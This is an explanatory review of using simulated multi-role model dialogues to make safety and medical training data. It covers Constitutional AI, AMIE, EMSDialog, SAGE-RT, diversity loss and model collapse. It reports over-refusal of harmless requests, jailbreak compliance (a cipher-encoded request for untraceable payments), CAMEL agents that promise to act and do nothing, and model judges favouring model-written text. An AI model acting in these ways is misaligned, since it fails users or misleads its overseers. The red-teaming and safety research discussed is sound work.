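# Simulated multi-role dialogue as safety training data, and whether it can replace expert annotation

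## What simulated multi-role dialogue is and which expert work it might replace

In simulated multi-role dialogue, language models play all or most of the participants in a conversation, which developers then use to train another model. It is a form of synthetic data, which is training data that a model writes or labels instead of a person. The usual alternative is expert data, which qualified people in a field write, label or correct. Most of the work so far concerns medicine and counselling, where expert data is hard to get and a bad answer can hurt someone.

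Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. Language models play the patient and every other role in the conversation. The model in the domain-expert role, here a doctor, answers that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, suggests paracetamol and cites a journal article. A safety reviewer compares the answer with a list of written rules and objects that it doesn't tell the patient to seek urgent care for black stools or a blow to the head. A reference checker looks up the article, finds that it concerns a different drug and rejects the citation. The doctor then rewrites the answer with the warning and a source that supports it, and the corrected exchange goes into a training set. *RxSafeBench* (2025) builds similar consultations around drug interactions and contraindications, but uses them to test models, not to train them.

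### How a dialogue becomes training data

The simplest use of the corrected exchange is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further to reproduce example responses, here the doctor's final answer. They can also pair the faulty draft with the corrected answer and mark the corrected one as better, which creates an item of preference data. Developers can train a scoring model on many such pairs, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher.

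The model that generates the data is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. *AutoSynth* (2025), a paper on automating such pipelines, states that a strong teacher cuts the cost of annotation, but that its biases carry over and the data often lacks variety or contains factual errors. For example, if the teacher's dialogues repeat an outdated dose, the student learns it.

Someone then has to score the student's answers. A language model that does this is called a model judge. Tests of safety training check for two opposite failures. The first is complying with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model give an answer its safety training forbids. In an example from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a user asks for payment methods the police cannot trace, writes the request in a simple letter cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The second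 is over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when an assistant will not tell a worried parent how much paracetamol is too much for a child. A student that learned only from a reviewer's objections might resist the jailbreak but also refuse to answer the parent.

### Where the method comes from

Role-playing between models became a way to make data in 2023, when *CAMEL*, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, had two copies of GPT-3.5 talk to each other. One played a user with a task, such as a stock trader who wants a trading program, and the other played an assistant with the right skill, such as a Python programmer. Written instructions fixed the roles at the start, and each model's message then served as the other's prompt. A model invented 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and ten tasks for each combination, which gave 25,000 conversations. Some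 went wrong in ways that anyone running such a simulation has to guard against. The assistant started giving the orders, or promised to act and did nothing, or the two kept thanking each other.

People preferred the pair's solutions to a single attempt by GPT-3.5 in 76.3% of 453 votes. That margin is hard to interpret because GPT-4, a stronger model, had first condensed the pair's conversation into a finished answer, while the single attempt got no such editing. The training result is more relevant here. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on these conversations and three other generated datasets, and the share of HumanEval programming problems it solved on the first try rose from 10.5% to 14.0%. The framework is still in use, and *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) runs its simulated doctor and patient on it.

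The safety reviewer role comes from a slightly older paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to elicit harmful answers. After each answer, they used a fixed instruction to have the model criticise its answer against a principle from a short list and then rewrite it. They ran this cycle repeatedly and fine-tuned the model on the final versions. In a second stage, the model produced two answers to each prompt and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices as preference data on harmlessness and combined them with human labels on helpfulness.

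About ten principles thus replaced the tens of thousands of human labels that such training typically needs, and crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant at least as harmless as one trained on human harm labels. But those human labels also came from crowdworkers. The experiment shows that a model can replace people at tasks that take ordinary judgement, such as recognising that an assistant should not help a user break into a neighbour's wifi. It leaves open whether a model can replace experts at tasks that take medical training, such as noticing that an answer about warfarin lacks a bleeding warning.

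Deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, trains the student to recall safety rules and reason from them without seeing them, whereas Constitutional AI uses its rules only to produce labels. OpenAI placed the relevant rules in a model's instructions, recorded its reasoning and answer, and then deleted the rules from the record. A second model with access to the rules filtered the results, and OpenAI fine-tuned the student on what remained. People wrote the rules but did not write or label the answers. OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in much besides their safety data, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from that data.

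Others combined role-play and self-criticism. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, had one model play everyone an answer might affect. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, applied the combination to medicine. Their system, AMIE, played the patient, the doctor, a moderator that decided when the consultation ended, and a critic that had the correct diagnosis. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, credits AMIE with pioneering this kind of simulated practice and calls transferring the resulting skill to real clinics a critical challenge.

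### Why specialised fields want synthetic data

*Optimsyn* (2026) describes the usual obstacles to collecting expert data in medicine, law and finance: expert curation is expensive, privacy constraints are strict, and labels are hard to keep consistent. In counselling, *Graph2Counsel* (Mandal and Arnaout, 2026) names privacy as the main limit on real data. Cost is also an obstacle in safety training generally, where *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) calls human-written reasoning about safety policies prohibitively expensive.

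Dialogues between people can be scarce in emergency care. Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *EMSDialog*, had 4,417 written reports from an American ambulance agency but only 149 dialogues between people, and their survey of datasets lists the sources of those 149 as role-play. Even a large collection of recordings can be noisy and cover few conditions. Tu and colleagues had 98,919 transcripts of real medical visits, collected over ten years from more than a thousand clinicians, but these covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit and were full of interruptions, slang and half-finished references. One round of simulation produced 11,686 dialogues on 5,230 conditions.

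The privacy and scarcity arguments are weaker than they look. When a simulation starts from real records, as in EMSDialog, somebody still needs lawful access to the records and has to remove the names. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models*, looked at 59 biomedical studies and classed only four as using synthetic data for privacy. Most used it as a training set on its own. Scarcity also makes synthetic data harder to check, because there are few real examples to compare it with. The human dialogues available to Ge and colleagues come from two collections that together cover at most ten diagnoses, while their synthetic set covers 43.

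### Four jobs inside "annotation"

Expert annotation can mean at least four different jobs. Experts choose the cases, deciding which patients, questions and dangers the training set should contain. They also write answers, label or correct answers they didn't write, and evaluate the trained model. Synthetic data may replace one of these jobs but not another, so the claim that a pipeline "needs no expert annotation" is unclear unless it specifies which job is being replaced.

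*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) extended AMIE from diagnosis to treatment over several visits. The table compares the project's division of labour with that of two projects above.

| Job | Bai and colleagues | Ge and colleagues | Palepu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Crowdworkers wrote the harmful prompts | Ambulance reports supplied the cases | A model wrote patient histories from web search results |
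| Writing answers | A model | A model, working from the reports | A model, with some real transcripts in the mix |
| Labelling or correcting | A model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Rule-based programs, and a model using an expert's style rubric | A model filtered the dialogues; clinical experts and a model supplied preferences |
| Judging the trained model | Crowdworkers | Diagnosis on 60 held-out human dialogues | Specialist physicians and patient actors |

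Models have taken over writing more fully than any other expert job. Labelling is split between experts and models, even within a single project. Palepu and colleagues used 2,043 preference pairs from human experts and 2,440 from a model. In 1,573 of the expert pairs, a clinician's own recommendation was paired with AMIE's and counted as the better one by default. Those labels depended on the clinicians' writing, so a team that stopped paying experts to write would have lost them too.

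*MeditronFO* (2026) largely automates case selection by having an open model read five sample questions and write a new one. But four clinicians first helped write the prompts, and they found mistakes in them. One prompt included an instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments, though in poorer settings an older treatment may be the one a clinic has. Another required questions to be evidence-based, a standard that makes sense only for answers. Such errors can affect every case the model writes. *TAF-MED* (2026), a set of medical test conversations, involved people more closely. GPT-5.2 criticised each of 550 draft scenarios, but the authors and physicians decided what to keep, revise or drop.

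The case for experts is strongest in judging, as AMIE's development shows. While choosing between designs, Palepu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare generated treatment plans with plans written by experts. On average, it picked the generated plan 75% to 95% of the time. They attributed this to the known tendency of model judges to favour model-written text. The generated plans may also have been good. In the final blinded study, specialist physicians rated AMIE's treatment decisions no worse overall than those of 21 primary care physicians, and more precise. Physicians were needed to tell the two explanations apart because the judge's percentages were consistent with both.

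Experts also do work that the word "annotation" doesn't cover. An emergency-care expert wrote the style rubric for EMSDialog, and the clinicians on the MeditronFO panel wrote prompts. In both projects, specialists who might once have written examples one at a time wrote instructions that apply to thousands of them. This takes far fewer hours, but fewer specialists look at any given example. For EMSDialog, one certified professional reviewed 43 sample dialogues, while model judges scored the full set of more than 4,400.

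### Whether anyone has tested the three roles together

As of December 2026, no published pipeline appears to use a domain expert, a safety reviewer and a reference checker to produce training dialogues and then test the three in combination. The closest is the pipeline of Palepu and colleagues, in which a simulated doctor answers the patient and a model then discards any dialogue with unsafe or non-evidence-based statements, invented drugs, or facts the patient never gave. The filter's criteria do not include looking up cited sources. Gemini 1.5 Pro both wrote and filtered the multi-visit dialogues, so the filter could miss mistakes typical of that model. The study with physicians evaluated the finished system, so it cannot show what the filter contributed.

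The parts exist, but in separate studies. EMSDialog has strict fact checks but rates safety only after the dialogues are complete. In *MetaSynth* (2025), one model calls on several expert roles and an evaluator to write training questions. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a general-purpose tool that combines screening for toxic content, generation and a check for invented claims. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes the fullest combination, a system with a dialogue role, fixed safety constraints and an evidence check on every factual claim, but that system answers patients who have left hospital and does not produce training data.

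Experiments that remove a single role suggest that the role's value depends on which model plays it. *MedSynth* (2025) generates pairs of medical conversations and clinical notes, and uses one model to vet the scenarios. Models trained on data generated with vetting wrote better notes than models trained on data generated without it, but performance fell when Llama 3.3 replaced GPT-4o as the vetting model. Each comparison used only 246 generated samples.

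A test of the whole combination would keep the cases and the teacher fixed, generate dialogues with neither checker, with each one alone and with both, and train a student on each of the four sets. Separate studies cannot replace this test, because the checkers may work against each other. For example, if a safety reviewer adds a bleeding warning to the warfarin answer, a strict reference checker may delete it as an uncited factual claim.

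## Choosing source material and covering the range of cases

To simulate conversations between a doctor and patients, a developer first has to decide which patients to include. The cheapest method is free generation, in which the developer prompts a model to invent both the patient and the conversation. The alternative is grounding, which ties each dialogue to a source such as a case record, a questionnaire, a graph of a client's problems or a list of harms.

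Free generation requires no access to patients. But no outside source constrains the facts, so an invented patient on warfarin may take a dose that no doctor would prescribe, and the model's tendencies determine which kinds of patients appear. Each kind of source material prevents some of these errors but has its own drawbacks.

| Starting material | Main cost | Errors it helps prevent | Errors that remain |
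|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | Almost nothing per case | Few | Invented facts, repeated typical cases |
| Case record | Lawful access, removal of names, software to compare dialogue and record | Symptoms, drugs or events the patient never had | Mistakes in the record, conditions missing from the collection |
| Questionnaire | Access to completed forms | Symptoms that don't fit the client's answers | Anything the form doesn't ask about |
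| Graph of a client's problems | Therapy transcripts and the work of converting them | Thoughts, feelings and behaviour that don't fit together | Too few clients behind the graphs |
| List of harms | Expert time to write and update it | Whole types of danger missing from the data | Dangers nobody listed, requests nobody would make |

### From ambulance reports to conversations

EMSDialog, the emergency-care dataset, shows that grounding takes much more work than pasting a record into a prompt. Ge and colleagues started with ambulance reports from 2017 to 2020. A program extracts the medical concepts from each report and the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. The score matters because a crew examines a comatose patient before asking anyone about medical history, but usually questions a conscious patient early.

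A model then plans the conversation as a list of topics, each linked to the fields of the report that support it. Two rule-based programs check the plan. One compares its medical concepts with those in the report and lists any that are missing or invented. Two terms match if they are identical or if their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) have a similarity of at least 0.8. The other program compares the order of topics with a map of permitted transitions, which the researchers built from official guidelines. The model revises the plan until it passes both checks.

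Next, a model writes the dialogue from the plan, and the same two programs check the result. The draft can still sound unnatural, for example when a medic says a patient is "combative" but the patient never shouts or resists. A third model rewrites such passages for up to five rounds, using criticism from a model judge that applies the expert's style rubric. The pipeline produced 4,414 conversations, labelled with 43 diagnoses in total. The conversations average about five speakers and 114 utterances.

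The certified professional who reviewed 43 of these dialogues, one per diagnosis, also rated dialogues that the same model wrote from the same reports in a single step. All the figures below come from this one rater. In the single-step dialogues, 68% of medical concepts matched the report, compared with 91% in EMSDialog. The professional found 45% of single-step utterances realistic, compared with 91%, and scored the dialogues' logical order at 1.85 out of 5, compared with 4.25. A simpler method achieved much of the gain in realism. With a prompt that included professional rules, one real example and an instruction to reason first, 86% of utterances were realistic, but only 75% of medical concepts matched the report.

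Ge and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to follow an emergency conversation turn by turn and name the diagnosis, then tested it on 60 human dialogues. With their better training method, accuracy at the end of the conversation was 67.2% after training on 89 human dialogues, 72.2% with single-step synthetic data, 78.9% with EMSDialog, and 83.6% with EMSDialog and the human dialogues together. The combination also cut the share of needless changes of diagnosis from 58% to 32%. A model eight times as large reached 80.6% without fine-tuning.

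The comparison with human data is lopsided, because it sets more than 4,400 synthetic dialogues against 89 human ones. It shows that a large grounded set can beat a tiny human set, but not that a synthetic dialogue is as useful as a human one. The gap between 72.2% and 78.9% is more informative about the pipeline, since both sets used the same reports and were nearly the same size. Even so, the test dialogues cover at most ten diagnoses, so most of the 43 went untested. The program that extracts concepts also found only 62% of them in a hand-labelled sample, and it can't enforce the facts it misses.

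### Counselling sessions from psychological graphs

A therapy client's problems are harder to list than a patient's drugs and vital signs, because much depends on how the problems affect each other. In Graph2Counsel, Mandal and Arnaout represent them as a graph. Each node is a psychological process, and each arrow shows that one process strengthens or weakens another, as when fear of judgement triggers overthinking. The paper uses 76 graphs, each from a real therapy session, but the sessions involved only six patients at one American clinic.

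GPT-4o turned each graph into several client profiles. For example, it expressed difficulty adapting to new roles as a chef's move to a new restaurant in one profile and as a widowed father's struggle to balance work and family in another. It then wrote 760 sessions, each based on a graph, a profile and techniques that real counsellors had used in the original session. Having a second model criticise each session more than doubled the cost without significantly improving quality, so the final pipeline omits that step.

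Four licensed clinicians ranked these sessions against matched sessions from three other synthetic collections. SQPsychConv starts from questionnaires that real clients completed, while CACTUS and MAGneT start from crowdsourced profiles. Mandal and Arnaout also fine-tuned Llama3-8B on each collection and had GPT-4o score the four resulting models' answers to 100 mental health questions.

| Collection | Sessions | Mean rank, counsellor competence (1 is best) | Mean rank, authenticity | Sessions rated unsafe | Student's overall score (1 to 5) |
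|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Counsel | 760 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 0.5% | 4.29 |
| SQPsychConv | 2,090 | 1.97 | 2.37 | 1.0% | 4.07 |
| CACTUS | 31,577 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 3.0% | 3.90 |
| MAGneT | 442 | 3.98 | 3.99 | 1.0% | 4.12 |

The clinicians agreed with each other fairly well and clearly preferred Graph2Counsel on authenticity. The safety gap is much less certain. Two clinicians judged each of about 100 sessions per collection, so the gap between 0.5% and 3.0% is about five judgements.

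The clinicians almost always ranked MAGneT last, yet the student model trained on its sessions came second in the test. Sessions that experts dislike can therefore still train a model that answers single questions well, at least by GPT-4o's scores. In simulated conversations of up to 40 turns, the MAGneT student did come last, with 3.26 out of 4. The Graph2Counsel and SQPsychConv students scored almost the same (3.81 and 3.80), so this result gives no reason to prefer a graph to a questionnaire. Within the project, a model judge also scored sessions about equally whether GPT-4o had the graph, the profile or both. Material from real clients may matter more than the form in which the model receives it.

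Grounding may even have introduced a fault. The CACTUS student did best on adversarial questions about symptoms, and Mandal and Arnaout suggest that stronger psychological grounding may encourage a model to go looking for symptoms. There were only 20 such questions, so this is still a hypothesis to test.

### Lists of harms and simulated societies

Records of ordinary consultations contain few attempts to misuse an assistant, so developers of safety data often start from a harm taxonomy, a list of dangers divided into categories and subcategories. In *SAGE-RT* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a model expands such a list to more than 1,500 harmful topics, writes raw text about them and turns that text into 51,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Some of the pairs use common jailbreak techniques.

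Kumar and colleagues tried the prompts on existing models and reported a 100% success rate against GPT-4o across the list's 32 subcategories. This rate is calculated over subcategories rather than single prompts, so GPT-4o may still have refused some harmful requests. The results also depend heavily on how finely the list divides harm. The prompts succeeded against leading models in at least 27 of the 32 subcategories (84%), but in at least 58 of the 279 narrower categories (21%).

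A dataset that can break models may also not be useful for safety training. A follow-up, *Efficacy of the SAGE-RT Dataset for Model Safety Alignment*, reports that models trained on SAGE-RT data gave fewer harmful responses than models trained on two popular preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and needed only a fraction as many examples.

A list that contains only harms can lead to over-refusal. For *Granite Guardian* (2024), people wrote a three-level taxonomy, models generated both harmful and harmless prompts, and people labelled about 2,000 of the resulting pairs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) adds pairs that lie on either side of the boundary between harmful and harmless. It also repairs failed generations instead of dropping their prompts. This protects coverage, because a pipeline that discards every refusal may lose the topics the teacher refuses most often.

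A taxonomy lists topics but doesn't provide people with a reason to ask about them. To create such people, Tang, Pang and colleagues (2024) simulated a society in *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation*. They collected 1,000 profiles from the social network X, removed identifying details and used a model to give each character goals and a plan. A program grouped similar characters, and a coordinating model selected which characters would learn of each action. A generator called MATRIX-Gen then turned the resulting scenes into requests. In one scene, an IT manager on a data science course asks how to improve a program that predicts fuel consumption.

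After training on 10,000 of these examples, Llama-3-8B scored 14.7% on Arena-Hard, a test in which a model judges responses to general requests. It scored 11.2% after training on Magpie, another synthetic set, and 5.6% after training on WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot. In a separate experiment, the researchers had a model sort Magpie's requests into realistic and unrealistic ones. Training on the realistic requests gave a score of 14.1%, compared with 10.2% for the unrealistic ones. The model had to class plain factual questions as unrealistic, so the type of task may explain part of that gap.

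Tang and colleagues also generated safety data, and the model trained on it did better than models trained on three established safety datasets. They tested the models on 100 harmful instructions, detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and scored helpfulness and harmlessness with GPT-4. Because every instruction was harmful, the test couldn't measure over-refusal.

### Why models repeat the typical case

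A model still has to fill in whatever its source leaves open, and it tends to choose typical details. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) compared customers invented by two versions of a model, one trained only to predict text and one that had also gone through alignment, the later training that makes a model follow human preferences. The aligned version produced only six personality types and strongly favoured the age of 32. A simulated clinic with the same bias would include few of the older patients who commonly take warfarin.

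The problem has two main explanations, and both may be right. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the annotators who label preference data. They tend to favour familiar text, so training rewards the model for typical answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) instead attributes it to the training objective, which rewards preferred answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

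A small calculation shows how the objective can magnify a modest preference. Let r(y) be the reward for answer y, and β the weight of the penalty. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to:

starting probability of y × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, 40% prefer answer B, and the starting model produces them equally often. Under Bradley–Terry, the usual model of such ratings, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If β is 0.1, the trained model favours A by about exp(4.05), or 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98% of the time although only 60% of raters prefer it.

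The timing of the loss of variety fits both explanations. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises earlier work reporting that variety survives supervised fine-tuning and falls during preference training. After alignment, for 40% to 79% of the questions in one benchmark, repeated answers to the same question all had essentially the same meaning.

### Measuring variety

Generated data loses variety when its wording, cases or behaviour are narrower than in human data. Researchers often measure only the wording. *TRIDENT* (2025), which presents a pipeline for safety data, argues that most existing safety datasets focus on varied vocabulary and neglect other dimensions of risk.

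Self-BLEU is a common measure of repeated wording. BLEU measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each dialogue with all the others as its references, then takes the average over the N dialogues:

Self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(dialogue i, all other dialogues)

A higher score means more repetition, but the sensible target is the score of comparable human dialogues, not necessarily the lowest score. Emergency crews follow protocols, so their real conversations repeat themselves to some extent. In the ambulance project, single-step dialogues scored 40%, single-step dialogues with professional rules 66%, and EMSDialog 53%. The single-step dialogues without the rules were the most varied, but about a third of their medical concepts didn't match the report.

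Mean embedding distance measures differences in meaning. A program converts each dialogue into a vector, e, and averages the distance between every pair:

Mean distance = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ ‖e(i) − e(j)‖, over all pairs i < j

Tang and colleagues used an average distance of this kind to compare their simulations. It rose from 0.61 when characters didn't communicate to 0.67 when similar characters did. But a collection can have a high average distance and still have gaps, for example if it consists of two tight clusters that lie far apart.

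Neither measure shows which cases are missing. To find them, a developer can divide the subject into a grid and count the cells that contain enough dialogues. For an assistant that answers questions about painkillers, ten medical backgrounds, five age groups and four levels of urgency make 200 cells. Suppose pharmacists mark 40 of them as dangerous, such as an older patient on warfarin who has just hit their head, and each of the 40 accounts for one in 2,000 real questions.

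If 1,000 dialogues matched real-life frequencies exactly, the chance that a given dangerous cell appeared at least once would be 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or 39%, and the data would cover about 16 of the 40 dangerous cells. If the teacher's bias toward typical cases made each dangerous cell five times rarer, the chance would fall to 9.5%, and the data would cover about four. If the other 996 or so dialogues filled all 160 ordinary cells, overall coverage would be 164 out of 200, or 82%, even though the data would cover only 10% of the dangerous cells, which matter most.

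### Repairs and what they achieve

Stratified sampling addresses the gap by setting a quota for each cell. In the painkiller example, a developer could request 15 dialogues for each dangerous cell, 600 in total, and spread the other 400 over the ordinary cells. *PersonaFactory* (2026) builds its simulated users from a grid of countries and occupations. *Building Responsible, Emotion-Driven Synthetic Dialogue Datasets* samples evenly across demographics, regions, goals and emotional states. Its dialogues were more coherent and safer than those from standard baselines, but its pipeline also checked for safety and removed duplicates, so the gain from sampling alone is unclear.

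Setting quotas means deciding what mix of cases the data should contain. *Beyond Individual Personas* (2026) matches synthetic dialogue to the behaviour of a whole population, and warns that this may also reproduce the biases of the source. In safety training, matching real proportions would leave most of the cells for dangerous cases empty. But a student model trained on data in which 60% of the examples involve danger may learn to send too many people to hospital, so a developer who oversamples dangerous cases should also test the student on ordinary questions.

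Removing near-duplicates is simpler. A program compares the dialogues' embeddings and drops any that nearly match another. The emotion-driven project removed 12.4% redundancy this way in producing its 50,470 dialogues. This saves training time and stops common cases from dominating. But it can't add a missing case, so the data in the painkiller example would still cover four dangerous cells.

Using several teacher models helps if they have different tendencies. Schaffelder and Gatt, who compare training on human and synthetic data, found that synthetic data from several sources preserved more variety in the student model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* notes that Gemma tends to use the name Elara while other models tend to use Elias, but it also cites evidence that panels of different models converge on the same answers to open-ended questions. Adding teachers may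 therefore vary the names of simulated patients more than their problems.

Prompting is an option that takes fewer resources. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several possible responses, with a probability for each, instead of a single response. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes filters that favour good but rare responses.

A more ambitious fix is to learn the range of cases from real conversations. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) object that a grid can only contain situations its designer thought of. They use a generative flow network, which learns to build objects step by step, producing each one with probability proportional to its reward. If three conversation plans have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a flow network would produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends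 towards producing the first plan every time.

Here the object is a sequence of moves, such as a question, a hint or an expression of confusion. The reward is high when the whole sequence has statistics like those of real conversations and when each move plausibly follows the last. During training, the network reduces the squared error

(log Z + log P(x) − log R(x))²

where P(x) is its probability of producing plan x, R(x) is the reward and Z is a number it learns along the way. If the error is zero for every plan, P(x) equals R(x)/Z, which is the proportionality it needs. A language model then writes one utterance for each move.

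Asthana and colleagues tested the method on maths tutoring and emotional support. The tutoring results below come from conversations that GPT-5.6-Terra put into words. Fidelity is the share of generated conversations that resemble typical real ones, and coverage is how much of the range of real conversations they span. For the last column, the researchers trained a classifier on each set and tested how well it predicted whether real students had resolved their confusion.

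| Source of the conversations | Fidelity | Coverage | Prediction score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Plans from reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Plans from a flow network | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Real conversations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Reinforcement learning produced realistic conversations, but mostly of one kind, so fidelity alone is a poor guide. Changing the language model didn't solve the problem. Coverage was close to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, while the flow network reached 0.59 using the same model.

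The flow network still depends on human data. For tutoring, it learned from 2,500 real conversations with every move labelled, and experts designed the features in its reward. Even so, a classifier could easily tell its conversations from real ones. The researchers didn't train an assistant on the generated conversations, so their value for safety training in medicine is unknown.

### Model collapse

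When each generation of models trains on the previous one's output, lost cases can accumulate. This progressive decline in quality, called model collapse, often affects rare cases first. In the painkiller example, even a faithful set of 1,000 dialogues has a 61% chance of missing any given dangerous cell. If the set misses a cell, a student trained on it learns nothing about that cell from the set, and if that student becomes the next teacher, its dialogues are less likely to include the cell.

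In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real medical notes, then trained four further generations, each only on the output of the previous one. In chest X-ray reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled output. Every generation began from the same original model, so the damage came from the data.

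Word counts are a risky way to detect lost content. In another set of notes, from eye clinic records, vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, but most of the new words were irrelevant, and terms for the subtypes of glaucoma fell by 78.5%.

These experiments used fairly small models in a closed loop, a harsher setup than in most simulation projects, where a strong teacher model generates data once. But even one round can do harm, as in a collection of clinical notes where the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real text to 464 in the first synthetic generation.

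Theory agrees that training only on synthetic data is dangerous. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simplified statistical model, that the expected gap from the real distribution after T generations is at least

1 − exp(−T² d / (128πn))

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n the smallest sample size. The gap runs from 0 to 1. Doubling the number of generations quadruples the exponent, and larger samples only slow the decline. The proof assumes that synthetic data replaces real data completely, and the same work finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

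*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) seems to disagree, warning that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Much depends on the definition of collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several, from any increase in error compared with using real data alone to the disappearance of rare cases. Under the first definition, a little synthetic data can cause collapse without any runaway decline. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, which is a demanding standard where natural data is scarce.

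The usual reply to fears of collapse is that developers can keep real data in the mix, and the medical experiments by He and colleagues support it. Generating more synthetic text didn't prevent the decline, but mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved diversity. Nobody has settled how much real data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) shows that an earlier lower bound can become meaningless for models with very many possible outputs, and derives a different one.

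The range of real data matters as well as the amount, because real data can restore only the cases it contains. Adding 89 human dialogues gave the ambulance project its best result, but those dialogues cover at most ten diagnoses. For the other 33 or more, the project has to rely on the written reports for protection, because they keep supplying real cases whichever model writes the conversation.

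## Assigning the roles and running the conversation

Once a developer has chosen a case, such as the patient on warfarin who wants ibuprofen, models turn it into a conversation. One model can write the whole dialogue in a single pass, or separate agents can take turns. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation, though several agents may run on the same underlying model.

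### One script or separate agents

A single script is cheaper, because it takes one request to a model instead of one per line, but the model writing it has every role's information. Suppose the patient has had black stools, a sign of bleeding, but hasn't thought to mention them. A model that writes both parts may have the doctor ask about stools only because the answer is in the case notes. With separate agents, the developer can give this fact to the patient alone, so the doctor has to ask the right question to learn it.

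Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a framework for simulated conversations, prove that separate agents can produce anything a single script can. Let λ stand for a model together with its prompt and sampling settings. A single script draws every line x(t) from

P(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1); λ)

Separate agents use λ(A) for one role's lines and λ(B) for the other's. If both equal λ, every possible dialogue has the same probability as before, so nothing is lost by separating the agents. Separating them also lets the developer treat the roles differently. As Luo and Laban point out, this doesn't show that the resulting data is better. Showing that would require a direct comparison on the same cases, which none of the projects below made.

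### What each role knows, who speaks and when to stop

Using a separate agent for each role doesn't guarantee that the agents have different information. *MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) gave the simulated client and counsellor the same intake form, which describes the client's background and main problem. The counsellor therefore knew the client's central negative thought before the client mentioned it. Only the client's attitude to therapy (positive, neutral or negative) was hidden from the counsellor. Real counsellors often have such a form, but a simulated doctor with the patient's full record has little reason to ask questions.

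With two roles, the developer can alternate them, as SPASM and MAGneT do. With three or more, a fixed order forces roles to speak when they have nothing to add, so some systems use a moderator to choose the next speaker.

The conversation also needs a way to end, or the agents may keep thanking each other, as they did in CAMEL. In SPASM, a separate model reads the last few messages and ends the conversation if the client's latest message signals closure, that message contains no question, and nobody has just raised a new problem. Otherwise the conversation stops after 25 turns per agent. In MAGneT, the client ends the session once its negative thoughts are resolved or it needs no further counselling, though its instructions require at least 20 turns.

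Both rules depend on the client's satisfaction, which is risky in medicine. A patient who says "thanks, that helps" after hearing that paracetamol is fine would meet SPASM's conditions even if the doctor never mentioned bleeding.

### MATRIX and the consequences of an answer

MATRIX, the 2024 system from Pang and colleagues, controls information more tightly. One model plays everyone an answer might affect. The simulation starts with a user's request and the model's first answer. In one example, the user asks how to steal money from a bank, and the model lists robbery, card skimming and online fraud.

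The same model then creates the characters, here a robber, a bank employee and a police officer, and gives each one traits and circumstances. It can also create objects, such as a bank, whose state changes as the characters act. It breaks the first answer into steps, and the character representing the user carries them out one at a time.

A role called the social modulator manages the scene. It checks each action against common sense and a written record of earlier events, and rejects any that aren't feasible. If an action is feasible, the modulator updates any affected objects, writes a short criticism of the possible harm, and adds the action and the criticism to the record. It then decides which characters could know about the action, so that a robber can watch the bank without the employee finding out. Those characters react, and the cycle repeats.

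The scene ends when no character has anything more to do, or when the modulator finds that one of the user's steps makes no sense in the scene. The experiments allowed at most four roles and 12 actions. The modulator then summarises the consequences, and the model uses this summary to criticise its first answer and write a better one.

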